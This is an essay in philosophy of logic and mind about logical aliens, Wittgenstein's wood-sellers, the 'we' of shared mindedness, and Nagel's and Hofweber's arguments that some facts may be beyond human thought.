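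The system keeps much of classical logic, including the law of non-contradiction, in the sense that "not both *p* and not-*p*" is always true, though it is also false when *p* is both true and false. Priest therefore accepts both the law and exceptions to it, which fits his view that some contradictions are true. However, the everyday inference from "*p* or *q*" and "not-*p*" to "*q*" is no longer valid in general.

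### Is Priest a logical alien?

A classical critic may say that Priest has changed the subject, and that his "not" is no more negation than the visitor's *ne*. But his rule for "not" is the same as hers, and they differ over whether a sentence can be both true and false. She can answer that "false" partly means "not true", so he has changed the meaning of "false" instead. Yet they agree about nearly every sentence, can say exactly where they differ, and can follow each other's proofs, which by any ordinary standard makes this a disagreement. Frege did not believe in alternative logics, according to Conant, but he could allow for rival attempts to set out the one true logic, and he could have regarded Priest's system as a failed attempt.

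Putnam remarked that talk of revising logic has no sense until an actual theory gives it one. Priest's system seems to be the kind of theory Putnam had in mind. In his replies, Conant distinguishes several things that a philosopher might call a logical alien. One is a philosopher whose conception of logic is remote from ours but who shares enough with us for the differences to be clear. Priest is an alien in this sense, and so is Conant, by his own account. Another, which Priest does not resemble at all, is an invented being that shares no standard with us.

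Priest grew up reasoning like everyone else and worked out his logic later, so his case may not show what it would be like to think by that logic from the start. A being that had always done so might be looking for its keys, which are either in the drawer or on the hook, and not find them in the drawer. It could not infer by logic alone that they are on the hook, because its logic allows that they both are and are not in the drawer. But if it also thinks that contradictions about keys never come up, it will go to the hook, as we would. Frege expected his aliens' laws to lead often to different results "even in practice", whereas this being would differ from us mainly in discussions of the Liar paradox, so it is no more alien than Priest.

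### What has to exclude what

The first side of Frege's dilemma was that an alien who contradicts us must share our logic. Priest's view requires a more careful account of what the alien must share. If someone tells Priest that the Liar is true and he replies that it is not true, he has not yet disagreed, because he may accept both claims. To disagree, he must rule the claim out by rejecting it, which he distinguishes from accepting its negation. He holds that nobody can accept and reject the same claim at once, any more than one can catch and miss the same bus. So Priest also relies on an incompatibility, but it is between accepting and rejecting a claim, rather than between a sentence and its negation as in Frege.

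The Logic of Paradox cannot provide this exclusion by itself. Its rules allow every sentence to be both true and false, and since every sentence would then be true, none would be ruled out. Priest rejects most contradictions, along with the claim that the moon is made of cheese, so he would accept Putnam's minimal principle. But he has to add the principle to his system, because it is not one of the system's laws.

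A being that accepted every claim and rejected none would be much stranger than Priest. Aristotle asked why someone who believed every claim and its denial equally would walk to Megara instead of staying at home, or avoid walking into a well. If the being steers round the well, it treats the well's presence as ruling out its absence, whatever it may say. If it treats no possibility as ruling out any other, it no more believes that there is a well than that there is none, and it is hard to see what it would mean for the being to accept anything.

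Frege's argument shows only that a thinker must be able to rule something out and must not accept everything. It does not show that a thinker must accept excluded middle, accept that everything follows from a contradiction, keep every contradiction out of its beliefs, or have a word for "not". The chimpanzees at Ngamba that gave up on a container once a stone had explained the rattle seem to have treated one possibility as counting against another, which is at least the beginning of ruling things out. A thermostat cannot be on and off at once, but only because its contact cannot be both open and closed, and it does not take anything to be true in either position.

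## People who count and measure differently, and who "we" are

Priest can say exactly where he departs from classical logic, and why. Wittgenstein imagined people who differ from us in something more ordinary and see nothing to explain. They appear in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of his notes from 1937 to 1944. They pile logs in heaps of varying height and charge for each heap by the area of ground it covers. They justify this by saying, "Of course, if you buy more timber, you must pay more."

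### The same logs at two prices

Suppose they charge one coin per square foot. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, compares a pile that covers three square feet and is two feet high with one that covers four square feet and is one foot high. The last row of the table shows what happens if someone restacks the first pile one foot high.

| Pile | Ground covered | Height | Amount of wood | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
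| Tall pile | 3 sq ft | 2 ft | 6 cubic ft | 3 coins |
| Low pile | 4 sq ft | 1 ft | 4 cubic ft | 4 coins |
| Tall pile, spread out | 6 sq ft | 1 ft | 6 cubic ft | 6 coins |

The low pile costs more than the tall one, although it contains a third less wood. The tall pile doubles in price when someone spreads it out. A customer with three coins could buy it, spread it out, sell it back for six, and buy two more tall piles. After ten rounds she would have over three thousand coins.

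These people calculate correctly, since three square feet at one coin each do come to three coins. If they have made a mistake, it is to treat area as a measure of how much wood there is. Wittgenstein suggested that we might show them this by taking a pile they call small and spreading its logs until they called it big. He thought this might convince them, in which case they had simply overlooked something. But they might also reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. We would then have to say, he thought, that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and that they have a different system of payment.

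Perhaps by "more wood" the wood-sellers mean wood that covers more ground. Then what they say about the spread-out pile is true, but it is hard to see why they say "of course". When we say that you must pay more for more wood, we are giving a reason for the higher price, because more wood burns for longer or builds a bigger shed. On this translation, they would only be restating that they charge by the area covered.

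David Cerbone, in a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), proposes replacing the word "more", as Wittgenstein's wood sellers use it, with "plonk", so that the familiar word does not mislead us. Suppose they call a pile "plonk wood" after it is spread out, and also call a larger number of silver pieces "plonk silver". Then "plonk" cannot just mean "covering more ground". It might mean something like "more valuable", and they might value wide piles for their looks or for religious reasons.

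Cerbone thinks we know too little about these people to say that they are measuring quantities of wood, correctly or incorrectly. We measure wood to work out how many logs will heat a house or how many planks a floor needs. A procedure with no connection to purposes like these would not be a way of measuring how much wood there is, even if it involved a tape and multiplication.

They do measure area, though. With the visitor's plastic bag, it hardly mattered whether the interpreter attributed an odd concept or an odd belief to the visitor, but a whole practice gives us more evidence than one sentence. We could find out whether these people have false beliefs about the amount of wood by, for example, watching them prepare for winter. If a family buys a wide, shallow pile, expects it to last until spring and is astonished to run out in January, it was wrong about how much wood it had. If it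 buys tall piles because they last longer, but still calls them "a little wood", then "a little" is a bad translation.

Psychologists have had to decide whether real people hold a false belief about number or understand a word differently. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed young children two equal rows of counters and then spread one row out. Many children said that the longer row now had more. Cerbone mentions Piaget's experiments but thinks children are a different case, because they are at least trying to speak our language and so we can correct them. In 1974, however, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson repeated the test with a naughty teddy bear that disarranged the row as if by accident, and many more children said that the numbers were still equal. One explanation is that when an adult deliberately rearranges the counters and repeats the question, children think she is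 asking about the arrangement. If so, some of Piaget's children understood "more" differently and had no false belief about number.

### Filling in the story

In "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965), Barry Stroud argued that the wood-sellers seem easy to understand only because Wittgenstein tells us so little about them. Stroud imagined one of them buying as much wood as he can possibly lift, then dropping it. The logs scatter over a wider area, which seems to mean either that he has just lifted more wood than he can possibly lift, or that there is now more wood that weighs the same. Stroud also asked whether such people think they shrink when they stand on one foot. Each answer raises more questions, and we understand these people less than when we started.

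According to Riegelnik, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud read the example as a way between two untenable views. One is Frege's view that the wood-sellers must be mad. The other is a version of conventionalism, which traces the necessity of mathematics to human conventions and so leaves room for other ways of counting and inferring. Michael Dummett had read Wittgenstein as an extreme conventionalist, for whom we decide at each step to treat a new result as necessary. Stroud replied, in effect, that we can choose between conventions only if we can understand the alternatives, and that we can't make sense of the wood-sellers' alternative when we try to describe it. *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity* argues that Stroud is closer to the truth than Dummett but ignores the part that decision plays in Wittgenstein's account.

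Cerbone agrees that the wood-sellers are hard to understand but objects to Stroud's explanation. Stroud assumes that they mean by "more" what we do, since otherwise they could not say that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Cerbone replies that they can utter those words without meaning what we would mean. The two views are closer than they look, because the absurdities Stroud describes arise from keeping the translation fixed while he adds to the story, which is a good reason to give up the translation.

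More detail can also make the wood-sellers less strange. In his 1939 lectures at Cambridge, Wittgenstein gave them a history. They do not live by selling wood, so what they get for it matters little. Long ago a great king told them to set the price by length and width and to keep the height of the piles the same, and later they stopped worrying about the height. Wittgenstein then asked what was wrong with that. Given this history, they are no harder to understand than judges who wear wigs. If nobody there cares much about coins, they might not even mind the customer who spreads out tall piles and sells them back.

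Stroud has not shown that nobody could sell wood by area, because his examples raise difficulties only for people who take area to be the amount of wood and who also lift, burn and build with wood as we do. Canfield (1975) thought Stroud's article one of the most illuminating on logical necessity, but Riegelnik contrasts Canfield's view of the wood-sellers with Stroud's verdict that they are unintelligible. Tripodi also stresses what the wood-sellers have in common with us. He takes Wittgenstein to be describing a genuine alternative practice, related to ours, in which people still set prices and distinguish a lot of wood from a little.

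### Beans that disappear

Wittgenstein also imagined people who count differently. In one example, children learn sums with beans that often vanish without anyone noticing. They put two beans with two more, count three, and grow up saying that two and two make three. In another, people see a row of five strokes as two groups of three that share the middle stroke, so they count it twice and get six.

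We can understand how these people came to talk as they do. Tripodi points out that this is all Wittgenstein claimed for such examples. Imagining different facts of nature helps us see how people might form different concepts, but gives us no reason to think that two and two might be three. The children have learned something true about beans, which they express in the words we use for arithmetic.

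Tripodi applies the same idea to all of Wittgenstein's strange tribes. On this view, when they seem to reject a necessary truth such as 2 + 2 = 4, they are rejecting a different claim, which sounds the same as ours or plays a similar part in their lives, but which nobody had reason to think necessary. If this is right, the wood-sellers are not like Frege's logical aliens, who were supposed to contradict the laws we accept. The explanation works well for "more wood", where we can say what the other claim might be, but it is less clear that we could always find one.

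### The talking lion

Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Many readers connect the remark with his idea of a form of life, the shared activities, needs and reactions within which people use words. He held that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. On this reading, the lion's words would mean nothing to us because we do not live as lions do.

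Understood this way, the remark is probably false. Lions get hungry, hurt themselves, look after cubs and lie in the shade when it is hot. A lion that made one sound whenever zebras came to the water and another when hyenas did would be no harder to interpret than the visitor who talked about gulls. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a different objection in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He thought we might understand a talking lion perfectly well, with the usual effort of translation, but would learn little from it about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs.

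Just before he mentions the lion, Wittgenstein says that one human being can be a complete enigma to another. A traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the people. She can translate "my cousin has refused the bread", but she has no idea why everyone at the table has gone quiet. Read alongside this, the remark about the lion concerns a kind of understanding that requires more than knowing the language, since we might know that the lion had said it was bored with the river and still not know what to make of it.

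This reading fits the passage better and makes the remark more plausible, but less useful to anyone who wants to limit what can be a thinker. The strange people in Wittgenstein's example are certainly thinkers. Being as baffled by a lion as the traveller is by her hosts would therefore give us no reason to doubt that the lion had thoughts.

### Williams's "we"

Wittgenstein constantly writes about what "we" say, what "we" would call measuring and how "we" go on. In *Wittgenstein and idealism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams asked who this "we" is. He thought readers would miss what was most interesting in Wittgenstein's later work if they gave the obvious answer, that "we" are a group of people, such as English speakers or modern Europeans, whom one could compare with the wood-sellers.

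Williams's argument starts from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which says that the limits of my language are the limits of my world. This sounds like solipsism, the view that only I and my experience exist, but the "I" here only marks the limit of the world and is not a person or anything else within it. In his later work Wittgenstein held that language is a social activity, so "my language" had to become "our language". Williams suggested that this "we" might also mark a limit, as the "I" had, rather than being one group among others.

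Rogonyan (2022), in *Исчезающий идеализм Витгенштейна* ("Wittgenstein's Disappearing Idealism"), traces the difference to what we can explain from outside. An anthropologist can compare how two peoples name colours or count, and may be able to explain why they differ. But she relies on her own ideas of evidence and explanation, and both peoples appear within her picture of the world. According to Williams, we cannot step outside that picture to explain why some things make sense to us and others don't. We can only explore it from within, by imagining stranger and stranger people until we lose track of what we are imagining. He sees the wood-sellers as alternatives *for* us rather than alternatives *to* us, because they show how far we can go while still making sense.

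Relativists may want to say that each form of life has its own limits of this kind, and that when we think we understand the wood-sellers, we see only how they look from within our own. According to Rogonyan, Williams replied that if all our knowledge of other groups is only part of our picture, then my knowledge of the people I live with may be only part of mine. The "we" then becomes "I", and the relativist ends up with the solipsism that Wittgenstein was trying to leave behind.

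This is a good reason not to conclude that we never understand others as they are just because we can understand them only by using our own concepts. But it doesn't show that our own limits are the limits of sense in general. Williams offered his reading as a model that might clarify Wittgenstein's ideas, and did not insist that Wittgenstein had held such a view. Queloz and Krishnan report in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein* that many people nevertheless took the lecture as an attack on Wittgenstein and published critical replies.

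### Being "so minded"

Jonathan Lear developed the idea in a 1982 paper and in "The Disappearing We" (1984). He began from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2 and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way as before. She can give him a formula or explain further, but he may take that in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that no formula or mental picture by itself fixes what counts as going on in the same way.

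When asked to keep adding 2 after 1000, most of us write 1002 without hesitation. *Who are we?* quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people can learn words and use them in new situations because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is similar to what. He thought nothing else guarantees that they will continue in the same way. Lear called what they share their mindedness.

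Lear then asked what 7 + 5 equals. The answer is 12, but he thought that anyone who has read Wittgenstein is tempted to add that it could be anything at all, as long as everyone were so minded. Suppose this were an ordinary truth about human beings, like the truth that people in Britain drive on the left because that is the custom. Then 7 + 5 would have been something else if we had been "other minded", just as the British might have driven on the right.

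Lear denied that this describes a real possibility. He said that we cannot grasp the idea of people who are other minded, because for persons to be minded at all is for them to be minded as we are. He thought our arithmetic only seems to depend on the accident that we share certain reactions, because when we try to describe an alternative, we fail. Since "for us" contrasts with nobody, it "cancels out" of the claim that 7 + 5 is 12 "for us".

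Lear thought the "we" still had a role. He compared it to Kant's claim that the words "I think" must be able to accompany all my thoughts. Adding them to a thought about the weather doesn't change what I think, but it reminds me that somebody is thinking it. Likewise, we can always add "we are so minded" to a sum. Lear hoped this would make our arithmetic objective without basing it on either local custom or a realm of numbers beyond all human practice.

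### Did anyone need reassuring?

One reply is that Wittgenstein never expected the "we" to vanish and had much more in common with relativists than Lear allows. Norman Malcolm, for example, took the "we" to refer to an actual human group, which Wittgenstein contrasts with other groups, real or imagined. Rogonyan reports that Malcolm thought this contrast lets us step outside our own form of life and assess it. The wood-sellers example gives Malcolm some support, because Wittgenstein says, apparently in earnest, that *they* have a quite different system of payment. But it supports him no further, because having another system of payment doesn't imply having another truth about how much wood there is.

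McDowell's reply in *Mind and World* is more sympathetic. He agrees with Lear that there are limits to what makes sense, but he objects to presenting the vanishing "we" as good news. Telling someone that nobody is hiding behind the curtain suggests that they had some reason to worry. In the same way, Lear seems to think that our hold on arithmetic was in doubt until he showed that no other minds could threaten it. McDowell thinks the vanishing "we" is part of why nobody should have needed reassurance. Our mindedness includes our ability to see what is so, rather than being a separate thing that has to be brought into line with the world.

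*Who are we?* strengthens this objection with a dilemma. Lear wants to support our way of adding by ruling out other ways. If we cannot glimpse the other ways at all, there is nothing to rule out, and if we can do more than glimpse them, our way is one of several. Mindedness also cannot independently support our rules, because Lear introduced it as the shared sense of what is similar and relevant that is involved in following them.

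McDowell accepts that if people had not shared certain reactions, nobody would have been able to add. If everyone began tomorrow to react to signs and examples in their own way, people would stop understanding one another, but this would not show that they had failed to understand one another today. In McDowell's view, which he calls naturalised platonism, the requirements of arithmetic do not depend on what people agree on, but a human upbringing can enable a person to recognise them.

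In that case, it is hard to see what being human contributes to the truth that 7 + 5 = 12. *Who are we?* objects that, on McDowell's account, a person can only recognise this truth or fail to see it. That may be all we should want, because although learning arithmetic changes the learner a great deal, it would be odd if it changed what 7 + 5 equals.

### Sid's chair

McDowell says that a special upbringing or make-up can let a thinker see a part of reality that others miss. The philosopher Charles Travis asks how it could do this without also determining what that part is like. If only people with a certain sense of humour can see that a remark is funny, we may suspect that they make it funny.

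Travis answers the worry by separating what someone says from whether it is true. In his example, Sid buys a chair in kit form and never assembles it. When a visitor points to the pile of parts and asks what it is, Sid says that it is a chair he hasn't got round to assembling, and this is true. Later, Sid has guests for dinner and is a chair short. He says that there is a chair in the spare room. This time what he says is false, although the pile has not changed.

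The word "chair" has its usual meaning both times. What Sid says with it depends on the occasion and on what people like him and Pia would then take someone to be saying. Their make-up therefore helps determine what he has said, but whether it is true depends on the pile of parts, which a guest can't sit on whatever anyone expects.

This fits the wood-sellers very well. When one of them points to the spread-out logs and says "now it's more", the customs of his people help to decide whether he has said that the pile covers more ground, that it is worth more or that there are more cubic feet of wood in it. Once we know which he said, we check it with a tape measure, a price list or a pair of scales, and his customs have nothing further to do. (They do settle what is on the price list, but they would not make it true that he had read it correctly.)

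*Who are we?* doubts that examples like the chair carry over to arithmetic, because it is not obvious what a sense of the occasion could add to the question "What is 7 + 5?" It may add a little. Someone who numbers the days of the week from one to seven may say that 7 + 5 is 5, since day 5 comes five days after day 7. Both she and an accountant who says 12 are right, because the occasion decides which operation each is talking about. But arithmetic leaves much less room for this than chairs do, and nobody's make-up decides the result of either operation.

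### Could anyone be other minded?

Travis's distinction also reveals a problem in Lear's argument. Lear denied that we could have been other minded in order to block the conclusion that, if we had been, 7 + 5 would have been something other than 12. But that conclusion would not follow even if we could have been other minded. If everyone had gone on as the pupil does, writing 1004 after 1000, they would have used the plus sign for a different operation, and 7 + 5, in our sense, would still have been 12. Similarly, if English speakers had called spiders "insects", spiders would still have had eight legs. Lear therefore does not need to rule out other minds to protect arithmetic.

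Whether he could rule them out anyway depends on how different an "other-minded" being has to be. If it only has to differ from us in what it finds natural, funny or important, there are plenty of examples. Wittgenstein's pupil finds it natural to write 1004, and Cavell's list of what people share includes a sense of what is outrageous, which varies even between neighbours. If the being has to share nothing with us, Frege's dilemma already gives us grounds to deny that it thinks, without appealing to human mindedness.

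Lear speaks of "fundamentally different" routes of interest, which suggests something in between. Such a being would have thoughts that were true or false and would treat some things as reasons for others, but its sense of what is similar and relevant would be so foreign that no human could follow it. Lear says we cannot get any grasp on this, but we can at least describe it in general terms, though not in detail. A person blind from birth is in a similar position with colour, and she would be wrong to conclude that nobody sees it. The comparison is imperfect because she can talk to people who see.

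What people can conceive also changes, as in Putnam's example of a traveller who returns to her starting point by moving in a straight line. According to Tripodi, Putnam thought such cases were no guarantee that anything similar would happen in arithmetic or logic. But if a geometer in 1750 had called such a journey impossible "for us", he would have been wrong to drop the "for us" on the grounds that he could conceive of no alternative.

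Tripodi discusses Annalisa Coliva's view that if the facts of nature had been totally different, there might have been creatures for whom 2 + 2 is not 4, though we cannot conceive of this in detail. He compares it with Descartes's view that God could have made necessary truths false. "Creatures for whom 2 + 2 is not 4" can mean creatures that use those signs for something else or never add, and there could certainly be such creatures. It can also mean creatures that add two and two and correctly get another number, but neither the bean example nor the wood-sellers' market helps us understand that.

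So Lear shows at most that we cannot picture a mind with fundamentally different interests. He concludes that there could be no such mind, which follows only if a mind has to be something we could picture. McDowell linked what a mind can be to what we can picture on the grounds that we get our idea of a thinker from ourselves and from people we can understand. But we also get our idea of a language from the languages we know, and we do not conclude that we could learn every possible language.

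### Who can join

Lear never says that only human beings are minded as we are, but his description of mindedness comes from Cavell, whose examples are very human, such as knowing when a remark is a joke, a rebuke or an apology. People without a sense of humour can learn to add, so doing sums can't require all of this. A visitor from another planet might write 1002 after 1000 when adding 2, agree with us about every sum, and never see why anyone laughs or apologises.

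It may be better to think of mindedness as several capacities rather than one package. Learning to add takes some shared reactions, such as treating each new number in a series as the same step again. Learning what counts as a rebuke takes many more, and learning to tell when a pile of parts is a chair probably takes a number in between. Who "we" are would then depend on the concept. The wood-sellers are among us when they count coins and measure the ground, but not, or not yet, when they say "a lot of wood". Similarly, the lion would understand what we say about hunger long before what we say about promises.

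Williams's "we" does not have to be human, since he introduced it as the limit of what makes sense and not as the name of a group. Twenty years after the lecture, he described his "we" as operating "not through a previously fixed designation, but through invitation" (quoted by Queloz and Krishnan). He was asking his readers to consider how far they agreed with him, without assuming in advance who they were, which suggests how a stranger could come to be included.

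An invitation of this kind can go to anyone who might be able to answer it. Spreading out the logs in front of the wood-sellers is one way of asking whether they see what we see. They may be convinced, or they may charge us more, which would show that they do not share that concept with us or do not express it with that word. They could also invite us, by showing us what they do with the wide piles. People often come to see the point of an unfamiliar practice by taking part in it for a while, and nothing Williams, Lear or McDowell says shows that the other participants must be human.

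## Beings who understand what humans never could

Taking part in a practice does not always lead to understanding it. Some people could attend lectures on general relativity for years without ever following the theory. In chapter VI of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel used people with similar limits to argue that there may be truths no human could ever understand. He described people who had, in the language of the time, a permanent mental age of nine, and who could never be taught some things that other adults know. He then imagined higher beings who stand to the rest of us as we stand to these people. The higher beings could truly say that there are aspects of the world they understand and we never could, just as we can truly say this about the people in Nagel's example.

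The nine-year-olds are clearly thinkers. If Nagel is right, a thinker can be permanently unable to have some thoughts that other thinkers have, and this may be true of us.

### The claim that everything is conceivable by us

Nagel was attacking the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains what "we" and "could conceive of" mean here. A person who has never seen or heard of snow may be unable to think about snow falling, but she could learn to, so snow is conceivable by her in this sense. "We" are people whose mental faculties are neither dramatically better nor worse than Nagel's own. If we could conceive of something only by becoming far more intelligent than any of us is, it is not conceivable by us.

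Nagel called this view a form of idealism. In a second paper, *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward objects that someone who holds the view can agree that mountains and foxes would still exist if every mind vanished. The view denies only that there could be things of a kind we could never conceive. This claim is about how far our thinking can reach, and it doesn't make the world depend on anyone's thinking about it.

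Nagel presents an argument that it makes no sense to suggest there may be things we could never conceive. Anyone who suggests this has to use general ideas, such as existing, being the case and being true, and suppose that they apply to something to which none of our more specific ideas could apply. On this argument, our general ideas apply only where our specific ones could. We learned to use "exists" in talking about trees, debts and numbers, and if we take away every kind of thing we could conceive of, "something exists" no longer means anything.

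Nagel replied that the nine-year-olds have general ideas too. Suppose they were the only people in the world, and one of them took up philosophy and wondered whether there were truths that nobody like him could ever understand. It would be wrong to tell him he was talking nonsense, because there would be such truths. Space-time would be curved in his world as it is in ours, for example. His idea of truth would apply to general relativity although none of his specific ideas would, and we have no obvious reason to think our own idea of truth is more limited than his.

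Edward thinks Nagel's reply is incomplete. He sets out the opponents' argument in seven steps and finds that the dispute is mainly about the premise that if any general concept of ours applies to a thing, then concepts within our grasp are enough to represent all its properties. Nagel writes that the view "at first sight seems crazily self-important" and that only philosophical reasons could lead a person to hold it, yet he never says why anyone believes it. Edward compares Nagel's reply to a case against determinism that only explains why it is natural to believe in free will. Davidson, whom Nagel names as an idealist of this kind, did offer a reason, based on Tarski's work on truth, but Nagel does not discuss it.

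The criticism is fair, but it does little to weaken Nagel's conclusion. If the nature of general ideas made the premise true, it would also be true of the nine-year-old philosopher, but it isn't. Anyone who accepts it for us but not for him has to explain the difference. Davidson's argument from Tarski doesn't help, because it assumes that we cannot understand truth apart from translation, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

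### A mate in four

Edward has a different objection to the view, which does not depend on missing concepts. A child who knows the rules of chess watches two people play. One of them resigns, and the child asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show her how on the board. She cannot follow the explanation, and tests show that she will never be able to follow one this complicated, although she can follow simpler ones.

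The child has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate. But to see that White can force mate in four, she has to see that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a third move such that, whatever Black replies, White can give mate. If Black has ten legal replies each time, White needs an answer to a thousand sequences of replies. The child can follow one "whatever Black replies" but loses track when three are nested.

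Someone who has never heard of chess also fails to understand why the player resigned, but that is because she lacks the concepts. The child has the concepts but cannot handle the thought they make up. Edward suggests that we might be like the child in relation to Nagel's higher beings. Their statements could be translated into English word by word, using only concepts we have, and we would still not understand them.

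He uses this to defend Davidson, who claimed that any truth that can be stated in another language can be stated in ours. That claim allows for truths that we could state in English but never grasp, so Davidson need not accept the view Nagel attacks. This is correct, but a translation into English sentences that nobody can follow would be of little use to Davidson's interpreter, who could not tell whether those sentences made sense in the circumstances.

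It is also unclear how deep the child's limitation is. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Thomas Hofweber (2018) asks whether there are ineffable facts, meaning facts that human beings can neither think nor state. He sets aside facts that are only too long for us to think through, such as the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so nobody will live long enough to think the whole fact, but we could think any part of it. He asks instead what we could not think even with unlimited time and memory.

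With unlimited time and a large enough notebook, the child could check that all thousand sequences end in mate, and so know that White can force mate. She might still not see how the plan works, just as a person can check a long calculation line by line without seeing why it gives the result it does. Hofweber distinguishes understanding a fact from being able to represent it. Anyone can think that there is something, but why there is anything at all may be incomprehensible.

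Nagel's nine-year-olds probably lack some of the concepts needed for general relativity, but they might also learn to use the words and still never be able to put them together. When Nagel says that higher beings could understand what we never could, he might mean that they have concepts we could not acquire, or only that they can keep more in mind and see more in it.

### Describing a fact and thinking it

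We can describe a fact without being able to think it. A father can believe that the main theorem of his daughter's thesis is true, although he could never understand it. He picks it out by a description, but we can't complete "he thinks that..." with the theorem itself. In the same way, we can say that there are facts of which we could have no conception, even though this seems paradoxical because saying it already expresses a conception of them.

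Haddock uses the difference between thinking about a fact and thinking the fact itself to state Nagel's view without paradox. We can think that there are facts we cannot think, and we can think about certain facts *as* facts of that kind, but we cannot think the facts themselves. Hofweber makes a similar point about language. A fact that we cannot state is not paradoxical, because we can still say plenty about it, including that we cannot state it. An object about which nothing could truly be said would be paradoxical, since saying so would be saying something true about it.

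This also answers a worry, like Conant's about illogical thought, that we have given our words no clear sense. We know what it means for something to fit the phrase "a fact that these thinkers cannot think", because we can apply it to the nine-year-olds and give examples. We can't give examples when we apply it to ourselves, but that doesn't show that its meaning has changed. The word "behind" means the same thing when you apply it to yourself, even though you can't see what is behind you.

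If a description can pick out a fact we cannot think, we could also give that fact a name. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, supposes that Alice is thinking about one fact and no other. We can then stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact. Pruss concludes that if an identifiable person can think about a fact on its own at an identifiable time, then some language can express it. He allows that people may be able to think about some other facts only in groups, so nobody could single one out to name it. Like the father, someone who learned "Xyzzies" in this way could assert something true with no idea what she had asserted.

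Hofweber imagines a highly advanced alien that gives us a name for one of its thoughts. If we add "is true" to that name, we get a sentence that is true exactly when the alien's thought is. Hofweber says this would be too shallow a victory for anyone who thinks that no facts are ineffable, so he does not let us borrow names for facts or propositions. He does let us borrow names for ordinary objects, since that is how we can talk about Socrates, whom none of us has met. He counts a fact as truly ineffable if an alien that had mastered our language could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried.

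### Haddock's dilemma for McDowell

Haddock uses Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds to argue against McDowell, who holds that thinkers are living, finite creatures and that whatever is the case is thinkable. The example shows that a creature's nature can prevent it from grasping some facts. Nagel's conclusion was about human beings, but Haddock sees no reason to limit it to them. There might be facts that no living, finite creature could think. If only such creatures can think, those facts would be unthinkable, and McDowell's second claim would be false.

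Haddock adapts another example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. McDowell holds that nobody can have a belief about a particular object unless it has causally affected them in a suitable way. But there might be "elusive" objects, which could never affect a creature with a body in that way. We could think about elusive objects in general, as we are doing now, but not about any particular one.

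McDowell therefore faces a dilemma. If he keeps his conception of the thinker, he has no right to assume that everything that is the case is thinkable. He wanted that claim because it would let idealism and common-sense realism coincide: thought could grasp the facts themselves, and the facts would still not depend on anyone's thinking them. If he keeps the claim, he must say that nothing in a thinker's nature could limit what it can think. The thinker then has to be a bare subject of thought, with no body or senses as part of its nature. But McDowell's account of how thoughts come to be about the world requires the world to act on the thinker's senses.

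In *Mind and World*, McDowell responded to Nagel by denying that his own view is arrogant. He said that improving our concepts is long and difficult, and that the concepts we have at any moment may not cover the whole world. Haddock points out that this does not meet the objection, which is about concepts that creatures like us could never have. McDowell has also approved of Davidson's argument, which he takes to justify refusing to make sense of thoughts that are intelligible, but not to us. Haddock answers that McDowell has not shown that the argument works, and that most philosophers think it doesn't. Haddock suspects that Davidson had a different target, the idea of two points of view with no wider point of view from which anyone could compare them. Nagel's case differs because the higher beings understand both what we think and what we miss.

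McDowell could better reply that for each fact there could be some living creature able to think it, even if no single creature could think them all. Haddock cannot answer this with Nagel's analogy. If the higher beings are alive, then what they understand is thinkable by living creatures. If they are not alive, Haddock would need an independent argument that they could be thinkers, since McDowell has already denied it.

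The elusive objects are harder to deal with, because the obstacle would be the same for every creature with a body. McDowell allows that theory can extend thought beyond what we can perceive, as it does in physics, and this might bring some of these objects within reach. But he has no guarantee that theory would reach them all, and no argument that for every fact there could be a creature able to grasp it. His later papers on Kant and Hegel made his position harder to defend. Kant had allowed that other beings might have senses that do not present things in space and time. McDowell came to hold that any possible senses must present things in space and time, and Haddock objects that the more a thinker has to be like us, the more likely it is that some facts will be out of reach.

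McDowell's simplest option would be to give up the claim that everything is thinkable, which, as he admitted to Willaschek, his account of perception does not need. He would then have to accept that reality may include things no thinker could grasp.

### Living among the fractions

Hofweber eventually denies that there are any facts beyond us, but he begins by making a strong case that there are. Human minds developed to deal with stable, medium-sized things, some edible and some dangerous, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and we can imagine aliens whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed the bee's. There are also more facts than English sentences. English has only as many possible sentences as there are whole numbers, but there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and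 for each real number there is the fact that it is a real number. Finally, an exact match between what we can think and what is the case would need an explanation, and none is obvious.

He thinks the most serious gap would be in the structure of our thoughts. If we lacked only a name for some object, an alien could supply one. But a sentence such as "the road is wet because it rained" joins two whole sentences with "because", rather than simply saying that an object has a property. Human languages have a word that does this, but stating other facts might require ways of putting sentences together that no human language has and no human mind could learn.

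If there are many facts that humans cannot describe, it is puzzling that we never seem to come across one. We don't find indescribable things in everyday life, and scientists do not keep reaching questions whose answers can't be put into words. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose some people can name only the whole numbers, positive and negative, and can only add, subtract and multiply. Their answers are always whole numbers, so they never reach a number they cannot name.

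| Their question | The answer |
|---|---|
| What is 7 + 8? | 15 |
| What is 7 − 12? | −5 |
| What is 7 × 8? | 56 |

They can state the answer to every question they can ask, so they may well conclude that there are no other numbers. But there are infinitely many fractions between 7 and 8. These people would find them as soon as they learned to divide, or if someone gave them a single fraction such as ½ to add and multiply with.

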